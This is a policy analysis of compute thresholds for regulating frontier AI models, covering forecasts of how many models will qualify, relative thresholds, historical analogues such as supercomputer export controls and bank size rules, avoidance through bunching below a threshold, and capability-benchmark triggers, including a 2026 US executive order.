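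The regulator needs a ranked list of models to turn a target like that into a threshold. Epoch AI has published one that runs to mid-2025. Ten models on it have estimates above 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and eight more are probably large but have no estimate, so a threshold at that level would have covered between 10 and 18 of the listed models. A threshold of 10^26 would have covered only two of those with estimates, so the recommendation by Erben and colleagues makes sense only if training runs keep growing, as they expected.

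A regulator can also set the threshold by its distance from the frontier, meaning the largest models of the day. Heim and Koessler put the frontier in mid-2024 at 10^25 to 10^26 operations. A threshold above that range, like the one in the 2023 US order, focuses regulation on the few new models whose abilities are hardest to predict, but may miss existing models that are dangerous. A threshold at the bottom of the range, like the EU's, lets governments check what developers report about today's leading models. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 would add a margin of safety but require many more companies to test models that turn out to be harmless.

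Choosing a threshold by suspected danger is harder, because nobody has shown that a particular danger begins at a particular amount of compute. Heim and Koessler suggest working from known models. A regulator who thought in 2024 that GPT-4 deserved scrutiny should have chosen 10^25, and one who saw no existing model as worrying could have chosen 10^26. Heim and Koessler would judge each model as people use it, after fine-tuning and with its tools, and might then lower the threshold about tenfold in case developers later get more capability from the same base model.

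These methods can give the same threshold when a law passes but different ones later, because keeping the number of companies covered constant means raising the threshold, while keeping the level of ability constant means lowering it. Heim and Koessler add that the same level of ability does not necessarily stay equally dangerous. Defenders may gain as much from AI as attackers do, and society may adapt, so the threshold may need to fall more slowly than algorithms improve, or may need to rise.

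Cheaper chips let more companies train models with 10^25 operations, but do not change what a model trained with that much compute can do. Heim and Koessler therefore think the EU Act's instruction to update the threshold for "increased hardware efficiency" may rest on a misunderstanding. Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise the threshold only if the aim is to limit the regulatory burden, and a regulator who raises it for that reason accepts more risk.

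### Forecasts of how many models will qualify

Kumar and Manning forecast the number of models above each threshold by estimating how much computation the world will have for AI and then dividing it among models. They used Epoch AI's database of notable models, which includes models that, for example, are highly cited, have over a million monthly users or cost more than $1 million to train. They fitted their method to 296 models from 2017 to 2023.

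Kumar and Manning first estimated how fast the total computation used for AI would grow. The database implied 6.3-fold growth a year, while a forecast by the researcher Romeo Dean implied 3.4-fold. They gave Dean's figure three times as much weight, which produces about 4.1-fold. They assumed that developers would use 40 percent of this computation to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to experiments and to running models for users.

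Next, they divided the training computation among models of different sizes. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90 percent of the total, and they assumed this pattern would continue. They also assumed the largest model would use between 5 and 50 percent of each year's total. Their program draws models at random from each size range until the models have used up that range's share of the computation. It repeats the whole calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions.

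As an illustration, suppose developers spend 10^27 operations on training in a year and the largest model takes a fifth of that, or 2 × 10^26. Models between 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 then share 90 percent of the total. If they average 7.5 × 10^25 operations each, there is enough for twelve:

(9 × 10^26) ÷ (7.5 × 10^25) = 12 models

The table gives the median forecasts, with 90 percent ranges in brackets. The counts are cumulative, so they include older models.

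| By the end of | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

A regulator's workload depends largely on how many new models cross the threshold each year. By the median figures, about 32 models cross the EU's threshold in 2026 and 48 in 2028.

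The ranges reflect uncertainty about the assumptions but not the obscure models missing from the database, so Kumar and Manning expect their medians to be somewhat low. But the number the EU regulates could be lower, because some of these models will never be on sale there. They also tested the method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the 90 percent range, though they had used data from those years to build the method, which makes this weaker support than a test on new data would be.

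Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reaches similar numbers by projecting investment. In its median scenario, the largest training cluster costs $200 billion by 2030. About 30 notable models exceed 10^26 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. If investment levels off at $30 billion a cluster and only one or two companies keep up, the figures are 10 and 61. In the high scenario, where investment reaches $1 trillion a cluster and many companies compete, the figures are 80 and 528. Epoch AI lowered its 2030 investment figures for the median and high scenarios because the original ones implied unreasonable electricity demand.

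The median of 30 is close to Kumar and Manning's 24 for almost the same date, but both forecasts use Epoch AI's database, so they could share errors. Erben and colleagues were far less certain: their ranges for the number of models above 10^25, at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, ran from 25 to 2,007.

### What Epoch AI has counted

Epoch AI lists 33 models that it estimates took at least 10^25 operations to train. They come from 12 developers, which is within the range the code's chairs had assumed. Only two have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26). Another 22 models are probably below 10^25, but Epoch AI could not rule them out. It does not count fine-tuned versions separately, and doing so would make the total much higher.

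The total of 33 in mid-2025 fits Kumar and Manning's forecast, which rises from 23 at the end of 2024 to 45 a year later. Epoch AI does not appear to have published a newer total, so nobody outside the companies can check the forecast for 2026.

Many of the individual estimates are rough. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 as high-precision. For some models it had to infer compute from benchmark scores, using the relationship between the two in models whose compute is known. When it tested this method on such models, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated that Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model trained with 7.9 × 10^24 operations, had used 1.5 × 10^25, which would wrongly place it above the EU's threshold. A regulator can use estimates like these to decide which companies to question, but not to determine whether a model near the threshold has crossed it.

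The count of models above 10^26 is the least certain. Epoch AI calls its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative and gives a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models makes the lower part of that range more plausible and suggests that the forecast of 24 models above 10^26 by the end of 2026 may be too high. Kumar and Manning assumed that developers would keep putting most of their training computation into runs close in size to the largest, but at least one leading company now gets very capable models from smaller runs.

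### Fixed and relative thresholds

Every compute threshold now in force is a fixed number. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the 10^26 threshold as intended to rise so that it affects only a small number of frontier systems, but California's law does not raise it automatically.

A relative threshold would stay current as training runs grow. It could cover, for example, every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, or the five largest models at any time. Epoch AI uses the top-five rule to label "frontier" models in its database and a fixed threshold of 10^23 FLOP to label "large-scale" ones.

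Suppose a law had used the factor-of-ten rule with Epoch AI's estimates. In January 2025 the largest estimate was 5 × 10^25, for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, so the threshold would have been 5 × 10^24. When Grok-3 came out in February, the threshold would have risen to 4.6 × 10^25. Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o, both at 3.8 × 10^25, would have gone from well above the threshold to below it because of one release by another company. The largest known run is now Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 according to Epoch AI, which would make the threshold 5 × 10^25.

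A threshold set at a tenth of the compute of the largest training run is attractive because it would give regulators a steady workload. Kumar and Manning forecast that 14 to 16 new models a year will fall within a factor of ten of the largest (90 percent range: 6 to 35), with little change through 2028. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used for frontier language models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest run grows tenfold in 17 months, so a model that used the most compute when released would stay above the threshold for about that long.

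The main drawback is that a developer cannot know in advance whether the law will cover its model. A company that began a run of 2 × 10^25 operations in December 2024 would have expected its model to be covered. If the run finished in March, the model would have been exempt, and the company might already have paid for an assessment it did not need. The regulator could also wrongly exempt a model by overestimating the largest run. If Grok-3 had really used 1.5 × 10^26 operations, the correct threshold would have been 1.5 × 10^25, and the company's model should have been covered. Developers can't calculate the threshold themselves because their competitors keep their compute totals secret.

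Kumar and Manning describe a version that helps with this. The regulator measures the largest existing model at the start of each quarter and uses that figure until the quarter ends. But Erben and colleagues note that training typically takes two to six months, so many runs would last into the next quarter. It would be simpler to fix a model's threshold on the day its training starts, as long as the regulator publishes the number.

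Even then, a relative threshold would track the richest company's spending rather than the danger. If one developer trained a model with 10^28 operations, the threshold would rise to 10^27 and exempt models like most of those released in 2026, though they would be no safer than before. The higher threshold could also exempt that developer's own smaller models. Erben and colleagues warn that leading laboratories might choose what to disclose to influence the threshold. They suggest tying it to the general trend in frontier compute instead of a single run, which would make this harder. Heim and Koessler would let the regulator correct the threshold even if it moves automatically.

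### Supercomputer export controls

In the 1990s, the United States tried to keep a computing threshold current. Exporters needed a licence to sell powerful computers to countries such as China, India and Russia, and the government measured the computers' power in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). MTOPS measures a machine's calculated peak speed, so the export threshold was closer to the cluster threshold in the 2023 US order than to a training-compute threshold.

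| Announced | Licence threshold for countries such as China and Russia (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| Before 1994 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers; 7,000 for civilian ones |
| July 1999 | 6,500 for military buyers; 12,300 for civilian ones |
| February 2000 | 12,500 for military buyers; 20,000 for civilian ones |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

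GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office, reports seven revisions and a nearly thousandfold increase in eight years. To keep up with fivefold annual growth, an AI threshold would have to rise a thousandfold in a little over four years.

The revisions still came too late for some ordinary products. In August 1999 Apple introduced the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer for designers and home users. It exceeded 2,000 MTOPS, the level above which a 1998 law required exporters to notify the government before selling to the countries of concern. Apple ran an advertisement about this, in which tanks surrounded the computer and the narrator said the US government had classified it as a weapon. President Clinton had announced a higher level in July, but the law gave Congress about six months to review the change, so it took effect only in January 2000.

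GAO's main criticism was that the government kept raising the threshold without finding out what the newly exempt computers could do. The 1998 law required the president to justify each increase to Congress by addressing whether other countries already sold such computers, what military uses the computers had, and how those uses would affect national security. GAO repeatedly found these justifications inadequate, starting with *Export Controls* (1999). The Register (2001), a technology news site, reported in March that a GAO specialist had told a Senate committee that the Clinton administration had not properly considered the security implications.

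The increase to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002, under President Bush, had the same weakness. It began with a letter from an industry coalition. The president's report predicted that ten named companies would soon sell 32-processor computers at the new level. GAO contacted all ten and found that only one was making such a machine. Commerce Department officials said they had not formally studied foreign availability because industry had made its case informally. Commerce rejected GAO's findings and said its own review had been thorough.

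GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) concluded that the controls were ineffective because they applied to individual machines, and a buyer could link many weaker, uncontrolled computers to get the same power. Changing the threshold could not fix this flaw in the metric. The State Department thought linked computers had made effective control impossible, but a Defense Department analysis found that they did not match a single powerful machine. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a different measure of speed.

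Training-compute thresholds avoid this flaw because they count operations across all the machines used to train a model. But the history shows the risk of updating a threshold under commercial pressure. Companies had a strong interest in a higher threshold and supplied much of the evidence for it, while nobody with a comparable interest in a lower one took part. An AI regulator that receives training totals and test results directly from developers would at least have better information than Commerce had in 2001.

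### The Tailoring Rule

An American agency also needs the legal power to change a threshold. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) learned this when it began to regulate greenhouse gases. Under the Clean Air Act, a plant needs certain permits if it can emit more than 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the permit and the type of plant. Congress chose those thresholds with pollutants such as sulphur dioxide in mind. Plants emit carbon dioxide in much larger quantities, so the same thresholds would have covered many ordinary buildings with large boilers. The EPA estimated that the number of operating permits would rise from under 15,000 to about 6 million.

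In 2010 the agency issued the Tailoring Rule, which raised the threshold for greenhouse gases to 75,000 or 100,000 tons a year. Almost everyone agreed the original numbers were unworkable for carbon dioxide. But in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the Supreme Court held that an agency cannot replace a clear number in a statute with one it finds more sensible.

The Court ruled that greenhouse gases alone could not trigger the permit requirements, so the EPA did not have to apply the original numbers either. The EPA could still require controls on greenhouse gases at plants that needed a permit anyway because of other pollutants. Those plants produced about 83 percent of greenhouse-gas emissions from stationary sources, so the agency lost little coverage. An AI regulator might have no such fallback. If a court found that a compute threshold had become absurd, the companies it covered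 would fall outside the law unless the legislature had included a second trigger that also applied to them.

The ruling concerns federal agencies that have no express power to change a number. Congress can still grant that power, as the FRONTIER Act would for increases. State courts apply their own law to state agencies, but California's officials would face a similar obstacle because SB 53 lets them only recommend changes each year.

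### Who should be able to change the threshold

The EPA's experience is a reason to let a regulator change the threshold, but the supercomputer controls are a reason to limit how it does so. The legislature could sensibly state the threshold's purpose in the law, such as covering the most capable models or keeping the number of regulated developers manageable, and let the regulator choose a number that serves that purpose. Without a stated purpose, the regulator cannot tell whether better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold or to raise it.

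Speed is the strongest reason to delegate. At fivefold annual growth, the largest training run becomes 25 times as large in two years, the longest interval the FRONTIER Act would allow between reviews. Heim and Koessler recommend checking at least every couple of months whether a threshold needs updating. Erben and colleagues recommend a review twice a year and lean towards a permanent expert body that follows developments between reviews, since a committee that meets occasionally would find it harder to build the necessary expertise. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also recommends that regulators be able to act quickly, and cites the European Commission's power to change its threshold without full parliamentary approval.

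The Commission has not yet used that power to change the threshold. A law could require the regulator to publish a decision at each review, with reasons, even when it leaves the threshold unchanged.

The regulator should be able to raise or lower the threshold. Erben and colleagues would lower it only as a last resort, because a lower threshold could suddenly cover many old models that nobody considers dangerous. Applying the lower threshold only to models whose training begins after the change would avoid that problem. Companies would object that the regulator could extend the law to them without a legislative vote. The legislature could address this by limiting how far the regulator may move the threshold on its own, for example to a factor of ten in either direction.

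Raising the threshold needs its own safeguard. The 1998 law on supercomputers required answers to the right questions, but the president could raise the threshold without answering them properly, and the departments ignored GAO's recommendations. GAO eventually suggested that Congress consider requiring full compliance with the law before any further change. An AI law could delay an increase until an independent body confirms that the regulator has tested a sample of the models it wants to exempt.

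Developers also need time to plan. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators publish a non-binding range for future thresholds, based on how fast training compute is growing. If compute grew four- to fivefold a year and reviews took place every six months, a regulator that wanted to keep covering only the largest models would have to set each threshold for training runs about twice as large as those at the time of the review.

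## Avoidance and bunching below a threshold

A developer who knows the threshold in advance can plan to stay below it. If many developers do this, their models will cluster just under the threshold, a pattern economists call bunching. The law then does not cover models that are almost as capable as some of those it regulates.

### The incentive to stop short

Extra training compute improves a model slowly. Suppose that a model's loss, L, falls with training compute, C, to the power 0.05:

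L ∝ C^(−0.05)

A developer who stops 10 percent short of the threshold avoids its duties, and the model's loss is only about half a percent higher than it would be at the threshold (0.9^(−0.05) ≈ 1.005).

At Clark's 2024 prices, the last tenth of a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $0.7 million. Without a law, the developer would pay for it whenever the improvement was worth more than that. Compliance adds about $1.1 million by The Future Society's estimate, so the improvement must be worth about $1.8 million. At 10^26 operations, the last tenth costs about $7 million, and compliance with New York's early bill adds only 6 percent by Rinehart's highest first-year estimate. Based on these figures, which leave out delays and the risk of fines, developers have a much stronger incentive to stop short of the European threshold than the American one.

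Developers who want a much larger model have less reason to stay below the threshold:

| Compute the developer would choose without the law | Increase in loss from staying at the threshold |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times the threshold | 0.5% |
| 2 times | 3.5% |
| 4 times | 7.2% |
| 10 times | 12.2% |

Heim and Koessler expect the loss of capability from using less compute to deter developers from avoiding a threshold, but that loss is substantial only for large reductions in compute. If developers stay just below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, the loss of coverage may matter little, because a model just above it in 2026 is often well behind the leaders. A model just below 10^26 operations, however, may be among the most capable.

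The problem also arises outside AI. *Over the Line*, a Congressional Research Service report on bank regulation, warns that a rule with a single yes-or-no criterion can create "cliff" effects.

### French firms at 50 employees

A French firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other duties. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2012), Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen studied the effect of this threshold using tax records for about 200,000 manufacturing firms.

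Firm sizes usually follow a power law, so on a chart with logarithmic axes the number of firms falls along a straight line as size increases. In France the line breaks at 50 employees, with too many firms just below 50 and too few between 50 and about 58. Beyond that, the line resumes at a lower level, which suggests that larger firms hire fewer people because each worker costs more. In the paper's 2016 revision, the three economists estimated from this pattern that the duties cost firms the same as a 2.3 percent tax on labour. Under other assumptions about how quickly returns diminish as a firm grows, their estimates ranged from 0.7 to 5.9 percent.

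Firms just below 50 employees also used more of other inputs. Annual hours per worker rose by about 3.6 percent just before the threshold, and investment per worker jumped. An AI developer near a compute threshold might spend more on data or better algorithms, which would make compute a worse proxy for capability near the threshold, where the law depends on it most.

*Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) suggests a different explanation, that firms under-report their headcount. The spike at 49 appeared in the number of employees firms declared on their tax forms but vanished in their payroll filings. The share of firms that under-reported jumped from about 50 to 70 percent at the threshold. Under-reporting by one employee was most common among firms with 50, and under-reporting by two among firms with 51. A wrong headcount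 on the tax form carried no tax penalty, but payroll errors could lead to heavy fines.

The false figures seem to have helped firms avoid their duties. About 60 percent of firms that declared more than 49 employees had a works council or had tried to elect one, compared with about 25 percent of firms just below that threshold.

Garicano and his co-authors had doubted that false reporting explained much, because firms also changed their hours and investment. They obtained similar cost estimates from payroll data, although the break at 50 employees was less clear. The payroll comparison is the better evidence about the spike itself, so the French case is stronger evidence of misreporting than of firms choosing to stay small.

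That is a warning for AI regulators, whose information about training compute currently resembles self-reported income more than wages reported by an employer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the European and American rules relied on totals reported by developers, with no independent technical means of checking them.

### American banks

Banks are a better test of whether firms really limit their growth, because supervisors examine their accounts closely. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd–Frank Act, which imposed extra duties on banks with more than $10 billion in assets and many more on those above $50 billion.

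Hou and Warusawitharana's *Effects of fixed nominal thresholds for enhanced supervision* (2018) counts the banks within 20 percent of each threshold, before the crisis and after the law. It does the same for $25 billion, where no important duties began.

| Assets | Banks just below for each bank just above, 2003–2006 | The same, 2015–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| $25 billion | 1.4 | 1.4 |
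| $50 billion | 1.6 | 2.4 |

The result at $10 billion is fairly strong. In the later period, an average of about 23 banks were just below the threshold and eight were just above it. At $50 billion, there were only about three below and two above. Liberty Street Economics (2016), a New York Fed blog, mentions reports of banks staying just below the higher thresholds but found too few banks there to tell whether this was a pattern.

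*Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) found that banks just below the thresholds increased their assets and loans more slowly and charged higher rates on commercial loans. Borrowers may therefore have borne some of the cost of avoidance.

Similar evidence comes from an older law, the Community Reinvestment Act, which encourages banks to lend in the communities where they operate. A reform in the 1990s made its requirements heavier for banks above $250 million. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Strategically Staying Small* (2022) reports significant bunching below that level from 1996 to 2004 but none from 1986 to 1993, before the reform.

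In 2018 Congress raised the $50 billion threshold to $250 billion. Congress also let regulators decide which standards should apply to banks with assets between $100 billion and $250 billion, according to the Atlanta Fed (2019). From 2020, duties increased in steps at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion.

The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) finds that, after the change, bunching below $50 billion decreased and banks grew past that level about twice as often. New bunching appeared below $100 billion and, more weakly, below $250 billion. The weaker bunching at $250 billion is consistent with the rules, since crossing that threshold mostly tightens existing requirements, while crossing $100 billion adds new kinds. Only five banks grew past $100 billion under the new rules, so the numbers are again small.

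Even a small compliance cost can cause bunching. The Cleveland Fed cites an estimate, inferred from the amount of bunching, that the requirements added at $50 billion in assets cost a bank about $1 million a year, or 0.002 percent of its assets. For an AI model trained with 10^25 operations, The Future Society estimates that compliance costs about 15 percent as much as the training computation.

### Whether AI models bunch

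These findings concern firms and banks. Whether AI models bunch is an open question, and public data are too poor to answer it.

Epoch AI lists few models above 10^25 operations, and its estimates from benchmark scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average in its own test. An error of that size could make a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations appear anywhere from 4 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25. Garicano and his co-authors show that much smaller errors, typically a factor of about 1.6, would make the break in the French data almost impossible to see.

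Anthropic's disclosure does not settle the question either, because the company did not reveal how close its models came to 10^26 operations. More efficient training could explain the low totals without any intention to avoid regulation.

A regulator with accurate compute totals could repeat the bank study by comparing the number of models just below and just above 10^25, before and after the duties began, and then doing the same at a level with no legal significance. But the EU requires notifications only from developers whose models exceed the threshold, so the Commission might notice a shortage of models just above it without seeing a cluster just below. Requiring a one-line report for any model above half the threshold would provide the missing data with little effort.

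### Pollution permits and split projects

Companies can also avoid a threshold by dividing one large activity into several small ones. American air-pollution law has dealt with this for decades. Under the Clean Air Act, the owner of a large industrial plant needs a permit before making a change that would significantly increase the plant's emissions. Suppose the threshold is 40 tons a year and the owner plans two new units that will each emit 25 tons. The owner needs a permit only if the two units are counted together.

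Under *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Nonattainment New Source Review (NNSR)* (2018), the EPA adds together activities that are "substantially related". The main test is whether they depend on each other technically or economically. Timing alone does not make two activities one project. If they are more than three years apart, the EPA presumes that they are separate, but evidence of a single phased investment plan can rebut that presumption.

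The agency tried to write a more exact rule in 2006 and gave up because it could not find a clear dividing line. It published the current interpretation in 2009, suspended it during a review, and put it into effect only in 2018.

The EPA's interpretation also has limited legal force. ALL4's *Good News on New Source Review* reports that on 28 July 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a separate rule that lets companies count a project's emission cuts as well as its increases. Environmental groups had argued that companies could avoid review by bundling unrelated activities into one project. According to hbc.law, the court noted that the EPA's interpretation does not bind state and local authorities, which issue most of the permits. The European Commission's detailed rules for counting compute are similarly weak because they are in non-binding guidelines.

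### Rules against splitting and stopping short

AI developers could avoid a compute threshold by splitting up the training work, under-reporting the total compute, or stopping training before they reach the threshold. These methods require different remedies, because stopping early is legal and better checks on reported figures will not prevent it.

The EU and California both count training compute cumulatively, which is the main defence against splitting training to stay below a threshold. Neither sets a time limit like the EPA's three-year presumption. Work shared between companies is harder to cover, as the EU's one-third rule for modified models shows, and New York has dropped its test for distilled models.

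Erben and colleagues warn that every definition of cumulative compute encourages developers to find designs that technically comply but defeat the definition's purpose. Lawmakers could help by adding a general clause that treats training by separate companies as one project when it follows a common plan, much as the EPA does with related construction. Developers would lose some certainty, but the clause would not affect a start-up that independently fine-tunes an open model.

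Avoidance by splitting work between companies under common ownership is easier to prevent. Garicano and his co-authors found that the break at 50 employees was weaker when they added subsidiaries together, which suggests that some French groups had split their staff between companies. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue together but does not expressly do the same for their compute. Lawmakers could fix this by counting affiliates' compute together too.

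The best way to deter developers from staying below a threshold to avoid regulation is to let regulators designate models below it as subject to the rules. The European Commission has this power, but Californian officials do not. If a developer thinks there is a 50 percent chance of designation, staying below the threshold saves only half the compliance cost on average. In practice the deterrent is probably much weaker, because the Commission has given low priority to the criteria for designation.

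Adding duties in smaller steps as compute rises would also reduce avoidance. The weaker bunching at $250 billion suggests that firms have less reason to avoid a threshold that mostly tightens duties they already have. An AI law could require a short report at one level of compute and full evaluations at a higher one, so that avoiding either threshold would not be worth much effort.

### Checking reported compute

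Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report two estimates of training compute, one from the model's size and data and the other from the hardware. Suppose a company reports a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 7.5 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (7.5 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

It also reports 8 million chip-hours on H100s. At half of peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, those chips would perform about 1.4 × 10^25 operations, well above the European threshold. The mismatch could be innocent. The two estimates would agree if the chips had run at 32 percent of peak speed, and some of the time might have gone on failed experiments that do not count. A regulator should ask for the records before accusing the company.

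However, two estimates from the same company are not independent. The French payroll data were useful because firms filed them separately and faced fines for errors. For AI, the closest equivalent is a cloud company's billing records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says this kind of check is possible with current systems. It also describes a proposal for cloud companies to track each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold.

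Billing records do not cover training on a developer's own machines, and Erben and colleagues add that it is unclear whether the AI Act gives regulators the right to obtain these records. They suggest keeping a register of large computing clusters, which would at least show who could train a model above the threshold.

Regulators could also investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. Because Epoch AI's estimates contain errors, this would work only for large discrepancies. It would also flag honest developers with better methods, and many of Anthropic's 2026 models might look suspicious for that reason.

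Employees can often explain a discrepancy that outsiders can only detect. Erben and colleagues recommend protected reporting channels for staff at AI developers and cloud companies. The EU's whistleblower channel and California's protection against retaliation matter most when a developer trains on its own hardware, because no cloud company has records to compare with the developer's figures.

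## Capability evaluations as the trigger

A developer who trains more efficiently can stay below a compute threshold and still build a model as capable as those the law covers. A capability trigger closes this gap by applying the duties to any model that reaches a set score on an evaluation, however much compute its developer used.

An evaluation can measure general ability, such as answering science questions and writing code, or a specific dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks. General ability is a closer proxy for danger than compute, but it is still a proxy. A hacking test measures one hazard more directly, but a model can fail it and still have dangerous abilities in biology.

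### Why test capability

A good evaluation detects improvements that add little to a model's compute total, such as those from better data, distillation or access to tools. Heim and Koessler rate capability evaluations as more closely correlated with risk than training compute. A capability trigger could also cover the Claude models that fall below the American states' compute threshold, without a change to that threshold.

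In the EU, where compute only creates a presumption about a model's capabilities, a reliable score would let the Commission check them directly.

### One score from several benchmarks

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, designed such a score for the Commission's research centre. They wrote as outside experts, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted their method. It combines several benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) in four steps:

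1. Run a wide range of models on every benchmark and put the results in a table.
2. For each benchmark, subtract the average score and divide by the spread, so that all the benchmarks are on the same scale.
3. Use principal component analysis, a statistical technique, to find the weighted sum of the scores that best captures the differences between models. The authors interpret this sum as general capability.
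4. Choose a reference model that is just capable enough to be covered, and use its score as the cut-off.

They tried this on 33 models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA-diamond (science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour), the hardest level of MATH, and HumanEval (short programming tasks). The result was:

Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

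For OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they used as the reference model, this gives:

(2.60 × 0.735) + (3.27 × 0.439) + (2.30 × 0.476) + (1.98 × 0.902) − 5.25 ≈ 0.98

With unrounded weights, the score is 0.99, which became the cut-off. Nine of the 33 models reached it, including GPT-4o. The table compares three of the models with the EU's compute threshold, using the compute figures given earlier.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Capability score | Reaches 0.99? |
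|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | No | 1.11 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 (estimate) | Yes | 0.99 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | 0.52 | No |

The two triggers give different results for Qwen and Llama. If the aim is to find the most capable models, the score is the better trigger in both cases, because Qwen outperformed Llama with about a fifth of the compute.

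To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues would test models in stages. A model that scores below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. By their data, 19 of the 33 models would have needed only that benchmark. The rest would take the science and mathematics tests, and only those that did well would go on to the more expensive ones. The full proposal also includes two benchmarks on which models work as agents, fixing software and building machine-learning systems. The trial left these out, although the incidents of 2026 involved agents.

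The ranking was fairly stable. Removing any one benchmark reversed the order of only about 4 percent of all pairs of models. But a small change in score could still matter to a developer near the cut-off. Mistral Large scored 0.94, and it would have reached GPT-4o's level with about 1.6 percentage points more on GPQA-diamond, or three or four more correct answers on a test of 198 questions.

The choice of reference model matters more than the statistics. Only two of the 33 models would have qualified if the reference had been OpenAI's o1-preview instead of GPT-4o. The proposal leaves this choice to the regulator and recommends updating the cut-off and the benchmarks every six months. A benchmark would be dropped once the three best models were within one percentage point of the maximum, because it would no longer measure the differences between them.

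### Adding safety benchmarks

A general capability score cannot show whether a model will help with an attack when asked. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) therefore proposes a "dual trigger" that combines capability benchmarks with safety benchmarks, which test for harmful behaviour. A safety benchmark might measure how often a model complies with requests for dangerous instructions. On AILuminate, one of the broader safety benchmarks, many models fail more than 10 percent of the time.

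The proposal has two tiers. All general-purpose models would undergo cheap capability tests, along with quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models that scored well on the capability tests, or raised concerns in the checks, would then face detailed tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Models meant for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis would also face detailed tests, however weak their general abilities.

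It is less clear how capability and behaviour results would together determine a model's legal status. If the duties applied only to models that reached both cut-offs, a highly capable model that behaved well in tests would escape them, even though someone might later remove its safeguards. If reaching either cut-off were enough, the duties might cover a weak chatbot that often gave offensive answers. The law could avoid both problems by requiring closer examination of any model that reached either cut-off, without automatically imposing the full duties.

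Safety benchmarks are also less mature. Vanschoren considers those for cybersecurity fairly advanced, but those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. For now they are better suited to choosing which models to examine than to deciding which ones the law covers.

### The June 2026 executive order

The United States adopted a capability trigger after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company said the model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities, and it could also work out how to exploit them, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that by early May the Trump administration was reconsidering its opposition to AI safety measures.

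President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process for AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Unlike the 2023 order, this one contains no compute threshold.

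The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. It lets a developer ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will use it early to strengthen their defences. Government access lasts up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to those partners, so it can end well before any public release. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

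Giving the decision to the NSA makes sense for a hacking test, because the agency has the expertise and can keep dangerous details secret. But the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that the NSA is an intelligence agency, not a civilian body like the National Institute of Standards and Technology. That will make its decisions harder for outsiders to check. IAPS, an AI policy institute, wants the designation to depend on other dangers too, including biological weapons and the ability to speed up AI research. As written, the order could miss a model that is poor at hacking but very helpful to someone making a pathogen.

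### Export controls before the benchmark

The government restricted two companies' models before the benchmark was due:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs the order |
| 12 June | Commerce applies export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
| 1 July | Anthropic's models become available again |
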